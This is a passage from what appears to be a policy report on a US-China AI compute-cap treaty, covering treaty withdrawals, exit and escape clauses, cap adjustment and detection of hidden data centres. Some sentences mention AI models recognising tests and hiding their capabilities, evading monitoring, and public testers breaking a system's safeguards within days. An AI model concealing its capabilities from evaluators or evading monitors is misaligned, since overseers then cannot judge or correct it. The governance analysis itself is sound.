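A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the limit would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress over almost three years. A limit could also make things worse. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the waiting time to find better training methods. They could apply those methods all at once when the limit rose.

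Rivals would also have trouble agreeing on how to measure loss, which depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into units. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for one of its models only because it used the same units as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test set. The United States and China would need a test that both trusted and that neither side's developers could train on.

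Direct tests of finished models avoid the problem with reinforcement learning. Kaplan recommends combining such tests with measures of how much AI speeds up research, checks on whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. These measures would burden developers less than a research ban, but test results are easier to dispute than a count of operations, and they are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. OpenAI expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, which would let a model hide what it can do.

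Capability tests also come late, because inspectors can test a model only once it exists, and by then someone may have copied or stolen it. With a compute cap, they can stop a training run before it exceeds the limit. Tests are therefore better for correcting a cap than for replacing it. If models trained just under the cap score higher each year, the parties can estimate g from the results and lower the cap accordingly, without relying on a forecast made when they signed.

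## Why do states leave treaties openly, and do others follow?

A government that wants to escape a limit on AI can leave the agreement openly instead of cheating or waiting for better algorithms. In the repeated game, a government that cheats secretly gets 5 a year until the other side notices. One that announces its exit alerts the other side at once, so both race and it gets 1 a year instead of the 3 it got when both complied. It would therefore leave only if it had come to prefer a race, believed the other side was already cheating, or hoped that the threat would win it better terms, all of which have happened.

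### What lawful withdrawal does

Most modern treaties contain a clause that lets a party leave by giving notice, without anyone else's consent. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, explains that withdrawal ends a state's future obligations but doesn't excuse violations it has already committed. A country that trained a forbidden model in March and gave notice in April would still be responsible for training it.

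Scholars of international relations had mostly assumed that a state could only comply or defect. Helfer argues that withdrawal is a third option. A state that withdraws instead of staying and cheating in secret warns the others and opens itself to scrutiny, which shows a kind of respect for the rules. But its exit can also discredit the treaty among the remaining members.

Governments also use withdrawal to bargain. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture body, in the 1980s, depriving both of American money. It rejoined each organization after that organization had changed in ways it wanted. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities left the old global trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to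 accept a broad package of obligations that suited American and European interests.

Such pressure works when the other members need the state that leaves. Under a compute cap, either the United States or China could use it to try to reopen the terms at any time, because neither gains much from holding back while the other races.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles so that each side could count on being able to retaliate. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. Bush argued that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". This concern was genuine, but many Republicans had also wanted missile defences since the 1980s. Their party had just regained the presidency, and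 Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences for leaving.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed equipment for its missile and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, because a missile's range cannot be determined by looking at it. The United States gave notice of withdrawal the next month, and the treaty ended in August.

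The breach was probably real, and America's NATO allies accepted the evidence. But the United States had tolerated the breach for years, and by 2019 it had another reason to leave. China had never joined the treaty, and the head of American forces in the Pacific had told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated it if China had been a member. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

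North Korea used withdrawal first to bargain and then to escape inspections. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected there was evidence of undeclared plutonium. The next month North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing an American military exercise with South Korea and accusing the agency of bias. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production.

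That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea blamed American hostility and announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice period ten years earlier. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea most likely decided to leave in both 1993 and 2003 because inspections had come too close to a weapons programme it wanted to keep.

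The states that left the landmine ban seem to have left for the reasons they stated. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines, but Russia never joined and has used them widely in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would withdraw. They argued that the threat had grown since Russia's invasion and that their armies needed every option. None of them accused another member of cheating. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed much less likely.

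The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first exit in 2017, arguing that the agreement was unfair to the American economy. President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump announced the second exit when he returned to office in January 2025. Party politics explains this pattern better than economic cost does, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. According to *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, 67% of Republicans supported leaving the Paris Agreement and 80% of Democrats opposed it. The parties were similarly divided over the INF Treaty, with 73% of Republicans for leaving and 74% of Democrats against.

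### How New START ended

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) ended without either country withdrawing. It took effect in February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to reduce their arsenals to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on at most 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, and over the life of the treaty the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the location and status of their weapons.

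New START began to decline when inspections stopped in 2020. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, Russia also stopped sharing data on its forces. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and then withheld much of its own data in response. Suspension probably suited Putin better than withdrawal, because it let Russia protest without giving up the treaty's limits.

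New START allowed a single extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the main limits for one more year after the treaty expired. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that this would have preserved the numbers without the verification or the agreed definitions. Each side could then have decided for itself which weapons counted. Days before the treaty expired, Trump said "We'll just do a better agreement" (Averre, 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). He wanted China to be part of it. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

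Accounts of what followed differ. Lewis and Stein discuss a press report that American and Russian negotiators had informally agreed to observe the limits for six months while talks began. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) states that Trump rejected Putin's offer. If the negotiators did agree, neither side could check that the other was complying. Six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two countries were holding no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In October, Balzer argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) that the United States would be right to put more warheads on its missiles.

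Washington's main objection to the old limits was that they did not bind China. China has about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one, according to the Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*. But China's arsenal has more than doubled in five years and has grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2023, according to Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*. At that pace, its whole stock would reach 1,550 in nine or ten years. China has traditionally replied that the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. It also has a military reason to refuse inspections. Because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first, its small force must survive an attack, and Portal Obronny explains that disclosing details of that force would help an enemy target it.

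On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first time the three countries' leaders had met together. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limits, though Xi did not repeat the demand for American and Russian cuts first. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal arms control talks would begin, either with Washington alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). The five nuclear powers that made a similar declaration in 2022 have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. By December 2026 nobody was negotiating a successor to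 New START.

Some more modest arrangements have outlived the treaty. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* reports that the United States and Russia still use several Cold War measures, including advance notice of missile launches and round-the-clock crisis centres. On 11 September 2001 the American centre reassured the Kremlin that US forces were not preparing to attack Russia. These measures don't require either side to give up weapons, so neither has much reason to end them. The US-China channel for AI incidents could last for the same reason, but it would not restrain AI development.

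### Does one exit lead to others?

Some of these withdrawals set off others. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never taken effect. The Baltic states and Poland planned their exits from the landmine ban together, and Finland joined them within weeks. But no state followed North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or the United States out of the Paris Agreement after its first exit. Exits seem to spread when one state's new freedom directly threatens another, or when several states face the same outside danger. If either the United States or China left a compute cap, it would threaten the other in this way.

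Larger datasets show some clustering of exits. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) covers 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state left a multilateral treaty while others stayed. In 350 of them, another state had already left the same treaty. This doesn't prove imitation, because later leavers may have reacted to the same change in circumstances. But earlier research by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one state's exit from an organisation makes further exits more likely.

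Even so, most organisations survive. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. Using the same kind of survival model as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, they found that, on average, an organisation was no more likely to die in the year after a member announced its withdrawal.

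The effect of several members leaving is less certain. In an earlier working paper, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated that an organisation was about three times as likely to die when a third of its members left as when none or very few did. In the published version the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, probably in part because they had dropped two small organisations. One was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that lost three-quarters of its members in 1979. When most members leave an organisation that small, it ceases to exist by definition, so the withdrawals were not a separate cause of its death. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of organisations in general, but an agreement between the United States and China would also be too small to survive a withdrawal.

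The most surprising result is that organisations were more likely to survive after a powerful member left. The working paper found this for the leading state of a region, such as Brazil in South America or Germany in Western Europe, and the published study found the same using a broader measure of economic power. Of 51 organisations that lost a powerful member, 44 survived and five died. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and it later rejoined six. Sometimes a departure led to reform. In 1995 the United States announced that it would leave the UN's industrial development agency, which cost the agency a quarter of its budget. The agency then cut staff and reorganised, and Britain and Germany stayed because of these reforms.

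A powerful member's exit isn't necessarily good for an organisation, even though the estimated risk of the organisation dying in the following year is practically zero. The model produces estimates like this when an event never occurs among a small number of cases. Powerful states may also feel freer to leave organisations that are likely to survive, since they can rejoin later. When a founding member left, the risk of death was about five times as high, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think such exits may sometimes be a symptom of failure rather than its cause.

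The organisations that did collapse are the more useful comparison for a compute cap. Three of the five dealt with commodities. One was the International Bauxite Association, whose members mined the ore for aluminium. It collapsed after Australia, which produced 30% of the world's bauxite, announced its exit in 1991. Producers can't influence a market without the largest of them, whereas UNESCO can run schools programmes without the United States. A limit on AI has the same weakness as the commodity groups, because its value to each member depends on the others' restraint.

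Voters seem less easily swayed by a foreign government's exit. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) describes surveys in the United States and Argentina. Among Republicans, support for the Paris Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower after the American withdrawal of January 2025 than before it. In Argentina, news of the withdrawal made no meaningful difference to support. The researchers therefore think a cascade of withdrawals is unlikely. This is reassuring about climate policy, but governments would decide whether to stay in an AI agreement largely on security grounds, and could do so without waiting for public opinion to change.

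### What leaving costs

A state that withdraws from a treaty loses some cooperation from its fellow members. Schmidt looked at how often other states ratified treaties that the withdrawing state already belonged to. In the seven years after a first exit, fellow members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7.9% fewer of these treaties than similar states outside it did. For an average treaty with 25 members, that is 29 fewer ratifications than the 368 Schmidt would otherwise have expected. The decline began only after the exit, so worsening relations beforehand probably don't explain it.

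States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour, although they could also see the withdrawal. Schmidt concludes that a state that leaves damages its relations with the states it lets down but does not gain a general reputation for unreliability. More prominent exits did more damage. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, but only nine of the 222 first exits were from security treaties, and the study excluded bilateral treaties.

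This evidence suggests that no third country would treat the United States differently if it left a cap that it shared only with China. If the agreement had more members, more governments would resent an exit. But losing a few per cent of future ratifications is a small loss for a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance.

In a separate study, Schmidt finds that a state's withdrawal from a treaty pushes the remaining members to reform it, but hinders negotiations on other treaties because it damages relations. An agreement with many members might therefore improve after one leaves, but if there were only two members, the one remaining would have nobody to reform it with.

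### Which causes would an AI agreement face?

Four causes recur in these cases. The table includes New START, although it expired, because its limits lapsed for similar reasons.

| | Rival outside the treaty | Shift in power or threat | New government | Disputed breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 2002 | Partly: North Korea and others | Yes: a weaker Russia | Yes | No |
| North Korea, 2003 | No | No | No | Yes |
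| INF Treaty, 2019 | Yes: China | Yes: China's missile force | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Agreement, 2017 and 2025 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Landmine ban, 2025 | Yes: Russia | Yes: the invasion of Ukraine | No | No |
| New START, 2026 | Yes: China | Yes: China's arsenal | Partly | Yes: inspections and data |

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have an advantage over the INF Treaty and New START, because it would include the two countries with the leading laboratories. But a much weaker outsider can still cause an agreement to fail. China had about a sixth as many warheads as the United States when Washington refused to accept further limits without it, because China's arsenal was growing so fast. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country could take perhaps a couple of years to catch up with leaders that had halted AI development. This suggests that an AI agreement would face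 the same complaint much sooner, unless its members kept advanced chips away from everyone else.

Domestic progress could also shift the balance of power, for example if China became able to make enough advanced chips of its own. The United States left the ABM Treaty because its rival had become weaker, so a gain in relative power by either side can endanger an agreement.

Changes of government would mainly be an American problem. A 20-year moratorium like the one *A Narrow Path* proposes would have to survive five presidential elections. If the parties came to disagree about it as they did about the Paris Agreement, a single election won by its opponents could end it. A later president can repair some of the damage of leaving a climate agreement by rejoining, but a government that had spent four years training models above the cap could not easily give up what it had learned.

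Of the causes of withdrawal, AI would worsen disputed breaches the most. The United States and Russia argued for five years about a single missile, and Russia denied until late 2017 that it existed. A training run would be even easier to deny, and the two sides might also dispute whether three runs under the cap were one run above it. They would have less time to argue, because better methods could make the cap useless before they had settled whether anyone had broken it. A government that already wanted to leave, because of a state outside the treaty or a new president, could present an unresolved accusation as its reason, as the United States did with the INF Treaty.

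## How should duration, withdrawal and revision be written?

The closing articles of a treaty set how long it lasts, how a party may leave and how its limits can change. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer describes a dilemma in writing them. If exit is hard, some governments won't sign, and those that do may break the treaty when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. If exit is easy, governments will leave whenever compliance is inconvenient, and partners who expect this will put less effort into complying. A compute cap makes the dilemma worse because better methods keep weakening the cap, so it has to be revised often, and each revision gives an unwilling government a chance to get rid of it.

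Negotiators can combine several kinds of clause. A *fixed term* ends the treaty on a set date unless the parties renew it. A *withdrawal clause* lets one party leave for good, usually after a *notice period* during which the treaty still binds it. An *escape clause* lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving. An *adjustment procedure* lets the parties change the treaty's numbers without ratifying a new text.

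### If the treaty is silent

Where a treaty's own text leaves gaps, general rules apply, most of them from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 54, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty without an exit clause may leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

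Lawyers still disagree about which treaties imply a right to leave. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) explains that the wording of the rule on this was a compromise. Humphrey Waldock, who worked on the rules for the UN's International Law Commission, would have let states leave alliances and most trade treaties, but he listed disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. A compute cap resembles a disarmament treaty, so without an exit clause a party might have no lawful way out. When North Korea tried to leave a human rights treaty that had no exit clause in 1997, the UN Secretary-General took the view that it could leave only if every other party consented.

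Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely case for AI is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to overtake its members. But the negotiators of any serious AI agreement would discuss that possibility, so a government could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen it. The same is true of algorithmic progress, so the agreement needs its own clauses for both.

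Under Article 60, if one party to a bilateral treaty seriously breaches it, the other may suspend or terminate it. In a treaty with more members, the others can terminate it for everyone only if they all agree, but any one of them may suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret superintelligence project surely would.

The United States has never ratified the convention, so these rules would bind it only as customary law. Helfer calls it an open question whether the rules on exit are customary law.

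### Why a shorter promise can be more credible

Few treaties leave all of this to general law. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, analysed a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, concluded between 1925 and 2004. She found that 70% had a withdrawal clause and 19% had an escape clause. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration. The opening chapter of the same book, *(Re)discovering the continent*, adds that over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had an end date. Security agreements seem to offer fewer ways out. Helfer cites a sample of 142 treaties in which more than half of the security agreements had no withdrawal clause.

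Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a temporary promise can be more serious than one without an end date when the future is uncertain, because governments can keep a short promise for its whole length. Some permanent treaties are easy to keep because they require very little. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave exporting countries quotas for a limited term. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose capacity was growing fast, wanted room to expand. The limited term let both sides accept the first quotas. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The cooperation lasted for decades under a series of temporary agreements.

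A fixed term also reduces the hard bargaining that Fearon described. The better terms worth 50 to a patient government in an unlimited agreement would be worth only about 2.5 in a five-year one, so the government has less reason to hold out for them.

The danger is that a known end date can undo compliance from the start, as the repeated game showed. The coffee agreements avoided this because members could expect another agreement to follow. Let r be the chance of renewal, and suppose that a renewed agreement would last for good and that any cheating in the final L years comes to light at the expiry date and prevents renewal. Compliance in those years is then worthwhile if

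r ≥ (d − c)/(c − p) × (1 − δ^L)/δ^L.

With the first example's payoffs and a two-year detection lag, a 23% chance of renewal is enough to deter cheating. If successful cheating is worth 8 a year instead of 5, the chance must be at least 59%, and if it is worth more than about 11.5, even certain renewal doesn't deter it. A short AI agreement is therefore safest while the gain from cheating is still modest and both governments expect to sign another.

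### Why an escape clause has to cost something

Fixed terms suit gradual changes, and escape clauses suit sudden pressure. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that agree to keep trade barriers low. In each period, domestic companies put a random amount of pressure on each government to raise its barriers. Without an escape clause, a government under extreme pressure defects, and the agreement collapses. An escape clause lets that government break the rule for one period by accepting a penalty k, then return to compliance without retaliation from its partner.

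An escape clause lets a government break a rule and stay in the agreement if it accepts a penalty. The government complies if its gain from breaking the rule this period would be smaller than the penalty. If the gain would be at least as large, it uses the clause, provided the penalty is no higher than the most it would accept to stay in the agreement. But if both the gain and the penalty exceed that limit, it abandons the agreement instead.

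With the first example's payoffs, staying in the agreement is worth 2 a year more to a government than a race. That adds up to 18 from next year on, so K is about 18 if emergencies are rare. Breaking the rule for a year gains the government 2 in an ordinary year and 25 in an emergency.

| Cost of escaping | Ordinary year | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | Complies | Abandons the agreement |
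| 1 | Escapes | Escapes |
| 10 | Complies | Escapes, then returns |
| 20 | Complies | Abandons the agreement |

Governments will use an escape clause all the time if the required payment is too small, and the agreement will achieve little. If the payment is too large, they will behave as though the clause didn't exist. Nobody has to force a government to pay, because one that escapes without paying would face the same response as any other defector. An international organisation only needs to confirm that the government paid.

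Trade policy has followed the model only in part. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, a country that protected an industry had to compensate its partners or accept equivalent retaliation. Helfer reports that members used the main escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but that compensation and retaliation dwindled until they hardly mattered. Members came to rely instead on criteria that a country had to meet to use the clause, and other countries could bring a formal dispute over whether it had met them.

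The model also assumes that a country can return to its earlier position, which is roughly true of tariffs. A government that suspended a compute cap for a year would come back with a more capable model, which later compliance would not take away. Rosendorff and Milner point out that the Cold War agreements limiting American and Soviet nuclear arms had no escape clause. For AI, an escape clause makes more sense for obligations that a government can suspend without lasting harm. A government might, for example, keep inspectors out of a data centre after a cyberattack, provided it switched the chips off until the inspectors returned. The idle chips would be a visible cost that grew with each day of delay.

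### When should the limits end?

All these clauses deal with governments whose interests change. A limit on AI also needs a rule for deciding when it is no longer necessary, the subject of Finke's July 2026 paper. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty because it had succeeded.

The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a compute cap like MIRI's, and that some states outside it have a much smaller but real ability to build advanced AI. Members can't shut down one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

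Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria, listed here from most to least important:

- Accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real level of danger, even when companies are trying to satisfy it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell when the condition has come true.
- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

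The table gives Finke's ratings of seven types of condition.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits stay until all parties agree to end them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
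| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

Preparedness means safety research and society's ability to cope with problems such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. It is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to write it into a treaty. An expert council could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh the risks differently and refuse to let the council decide for them.

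A specific technical test would leave less to the council's judgement, but an AI system could pass it before its safeguards were reliable, and the treaty would then loosen its limits too soon. In a case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards, and no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

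The last two conditions in the table are easier to check but open to manipulation. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A period without incidents would show only that models trained under the cap were safe. If the treaty required a particular country to take part in the global project, that country could keep the limits in place by staying out.

Scher and colleagues would require several of these conditions together, including a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Finke recommends applying the limits at once for five years and leaving the details of how to relax them until later. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. The parties would have to accept these conditions,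 and if they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke adapts this design from the 1985 ozone convention, whose parties committed to research and left binding limits to a later protocol. Because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, Finke reverses the order and puts the limits first.

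### Would companies prepare for the end?

Finke concedes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years building data centres for permitted inference and saving better training methods for use after it expired. If a company's hardware grew as fast as the chip market, 2.5-fold a year, it would have about 98 times as much after five years. If its methods became three times as efficient each year (g = 3), they would be 243 times as efficient after the same period. Limits on chips and research would lower both figures but would also make the agreement harder to enforce.

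Finke prefers to spread out the jump by raising the cap in small steps. But the steps begin only if the parties agree on the conditions. If they agree on neither conditions nor an extension, all the limits end at once. A company that wants this outcome has to persuade only one important government to refuse, and it knows years in advance when the decision will come. Expiry by default therefore does invite preparation, and it rewards companies for obstructing the talks on what comes next.

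### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke bases the notice period on how long a data centre takes to build. The record is about four months. Suppose an outside state has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. If members gave four months' notice when construction began, they could resume training by the time the data centre was ready, even if the state matched the record. If no outside state could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

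This reasoning determines how quickly members should be able to leave. The remaining members also need notice so they can prepare for what the departing state will do with the chips and buildings it already has. At the efficiency assumed earlier for 16 chips, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days. Four months is ample warning if the departing state leaves its chips under inspection until the notice period ends. Otherwise, no notice period is long enough, because the state could complete a breakout within weeks.

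Four months is also short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. They found longer notice periods in treaties whose members are tempted to cheat, as members of a compute cap would be. But a very long notice period may lead a government that feels trapped to cheat instead of leaving.

The conditions of exit may matter more than the length of the notice period. The treaty could require a departing state to admit inspectors throughout that period, and to serve the full period again if it had suspended an earlier notice. The second rule would prevent a one-day exit like North Korea's in 2003. Some obligations could also continue after exit. Huikuri (2023) notes that the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, still applies to existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. An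 AI agreement could similarly require continued inspection of the chips a state obtained while it was a member. A government determined to race might ignore this, but the other members would then be responding to a breach instead of a lawful departure.

Members worried about an outside state could also raise the cap together, so that nobody had to leave. They would need a way to do this quickly.

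### Adjusting a cap without a new treaty

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which phases out these substances, has such a procedure. Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten limits on substances the treaty already covers, on the basis of expert assessments. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification by any parliament. It normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties.

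The parties have used this procedure repeatedly. The original protocol would only have halved the use of the main CFCs, but adjustments cut the limit for developed countries to zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records one set of changes, which the parties adopted on 7 December 1995 and which took effect for all of them eight months later, on 5 August 1996.

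Adding a new gas to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI agreement would need the same division between adjustments and amendments. The parties could, without ratification, adjust the compute cap and the size below which clusters are exempt from monitoring, but a new kind of restriction, such as a first limit on inference, would need to be ratified. Negotiators should therefore cover training, inference and chips from the beginning, even if some of the first limits are too loose to matter. Otherwise developers could move to an activity the agreement doesn't cover, as navies moved to cruisers when battleships were limited.

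Speed is a bigger problem, because an adjustment takes at least 14 months, with six months' warning before the meeting and eight months after it. In that time methods would become 3.6 times as efficient at g = 3 and almost 15 times at g = 10, so the new cap would be out of date by the time it took effect. An AI version would need deadlines of weeks, an assessment body that tests new models continuously, and national regulators with standing authority to apply a new cap. The parties could also write a yearly reduction into the treaty and use adjustments only to correct it.

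Majority voting would be harder to copy. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let other countries set its limits, and a cap that either rejected would not last. A state that can be outvoted also tends to want the right to leave. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, found that among international organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted vote than where they decided unanimously. If the smaller members of an AI agreement had to accept whatever cap the two powers chose, they would probably insist on an exit clause.

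### Expiry or continuation by default

Because each side has a veto, the default when the parties can't agree matters a lot. The limits end under Finke's plan but continue under the MIRI draft, which has unlimited duration. A state that wants to leave the MIRI agreement must give twelve months' notice and overcome further barriers.

An expiry date makes an agreement easier to sign. A government that doubts the danger risks only five years of lost progress and can return to the argument with better evidence. But expiry also lets a limit lapse without anyone having to take responsibility for ending it, as New START's limits did. If the agreement instead continues until a party withdraws, a government that wants to race has to give notice openly and may have to explain why.

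The choice also depends on which mistake seems worse. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause extinction will want the limits to survive a deadlock, because nobody could correct the mistake of lifting them too early. Someone who thinks the danger is small will worry more that a single veto could make a temporary ban permanent. Even if the limits continue, their effect changes, since a fixed cap gets looser every year.

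The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a compromise between the two. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, but many states without nuclear weapons would not commit themselves for so long. The two sides agreed on a first term of 25 years, followed by a conference that could extend the treaty either indefinitely or for further fixed periods. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could use much shorter terms. Its members might meet every two years to set the next cap, and if they failed to agree, the old cap would stay in force and keep falling by the yearly reduction written into the treaty. A government could then end its obligations only by withdrawing, and inspectors would stay in its data centres until the notice period ended.

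## How can cheating be detected in time, or blocked by the technology itself?

Careful clauses on exit and revision do little good if the parties can't tell whether the others are complying. In the repeated game, the threat of collapse deters cheating only if the parties detect it quickly. They also need time to confirm a violation and act on it before the cheater gets what it wanted. And a compliant government needs a way to prove its compliance, or suspicion will build as it did over Japan's Pacific islands.

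Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency aim to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. They allow about a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state would have to enrich it further before building a bomb.

### How much time is there?

The time available to detect cheating on a compute cap depends on how many chips the cheater has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined what might reveal data centres of different sizes. The table adds how long each data centre would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level MIRI's draft forbids, at the efficiency assumed earlier.

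| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 4 months |

The easiest sites to find would finish soonest. Inspectors would have to watch a 10,000-chip data centre continuously or keep its chips switched off, because monthly visits would be far too slow. Monthly visits would be enough for a 100-chip site, but inspectors would first have to find it.

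Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres with at least about 10,000 chips can be reliably detected if nobody is trying to hide them. They rely on a single test, in which a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might still escape notice if a state actively conceals it.

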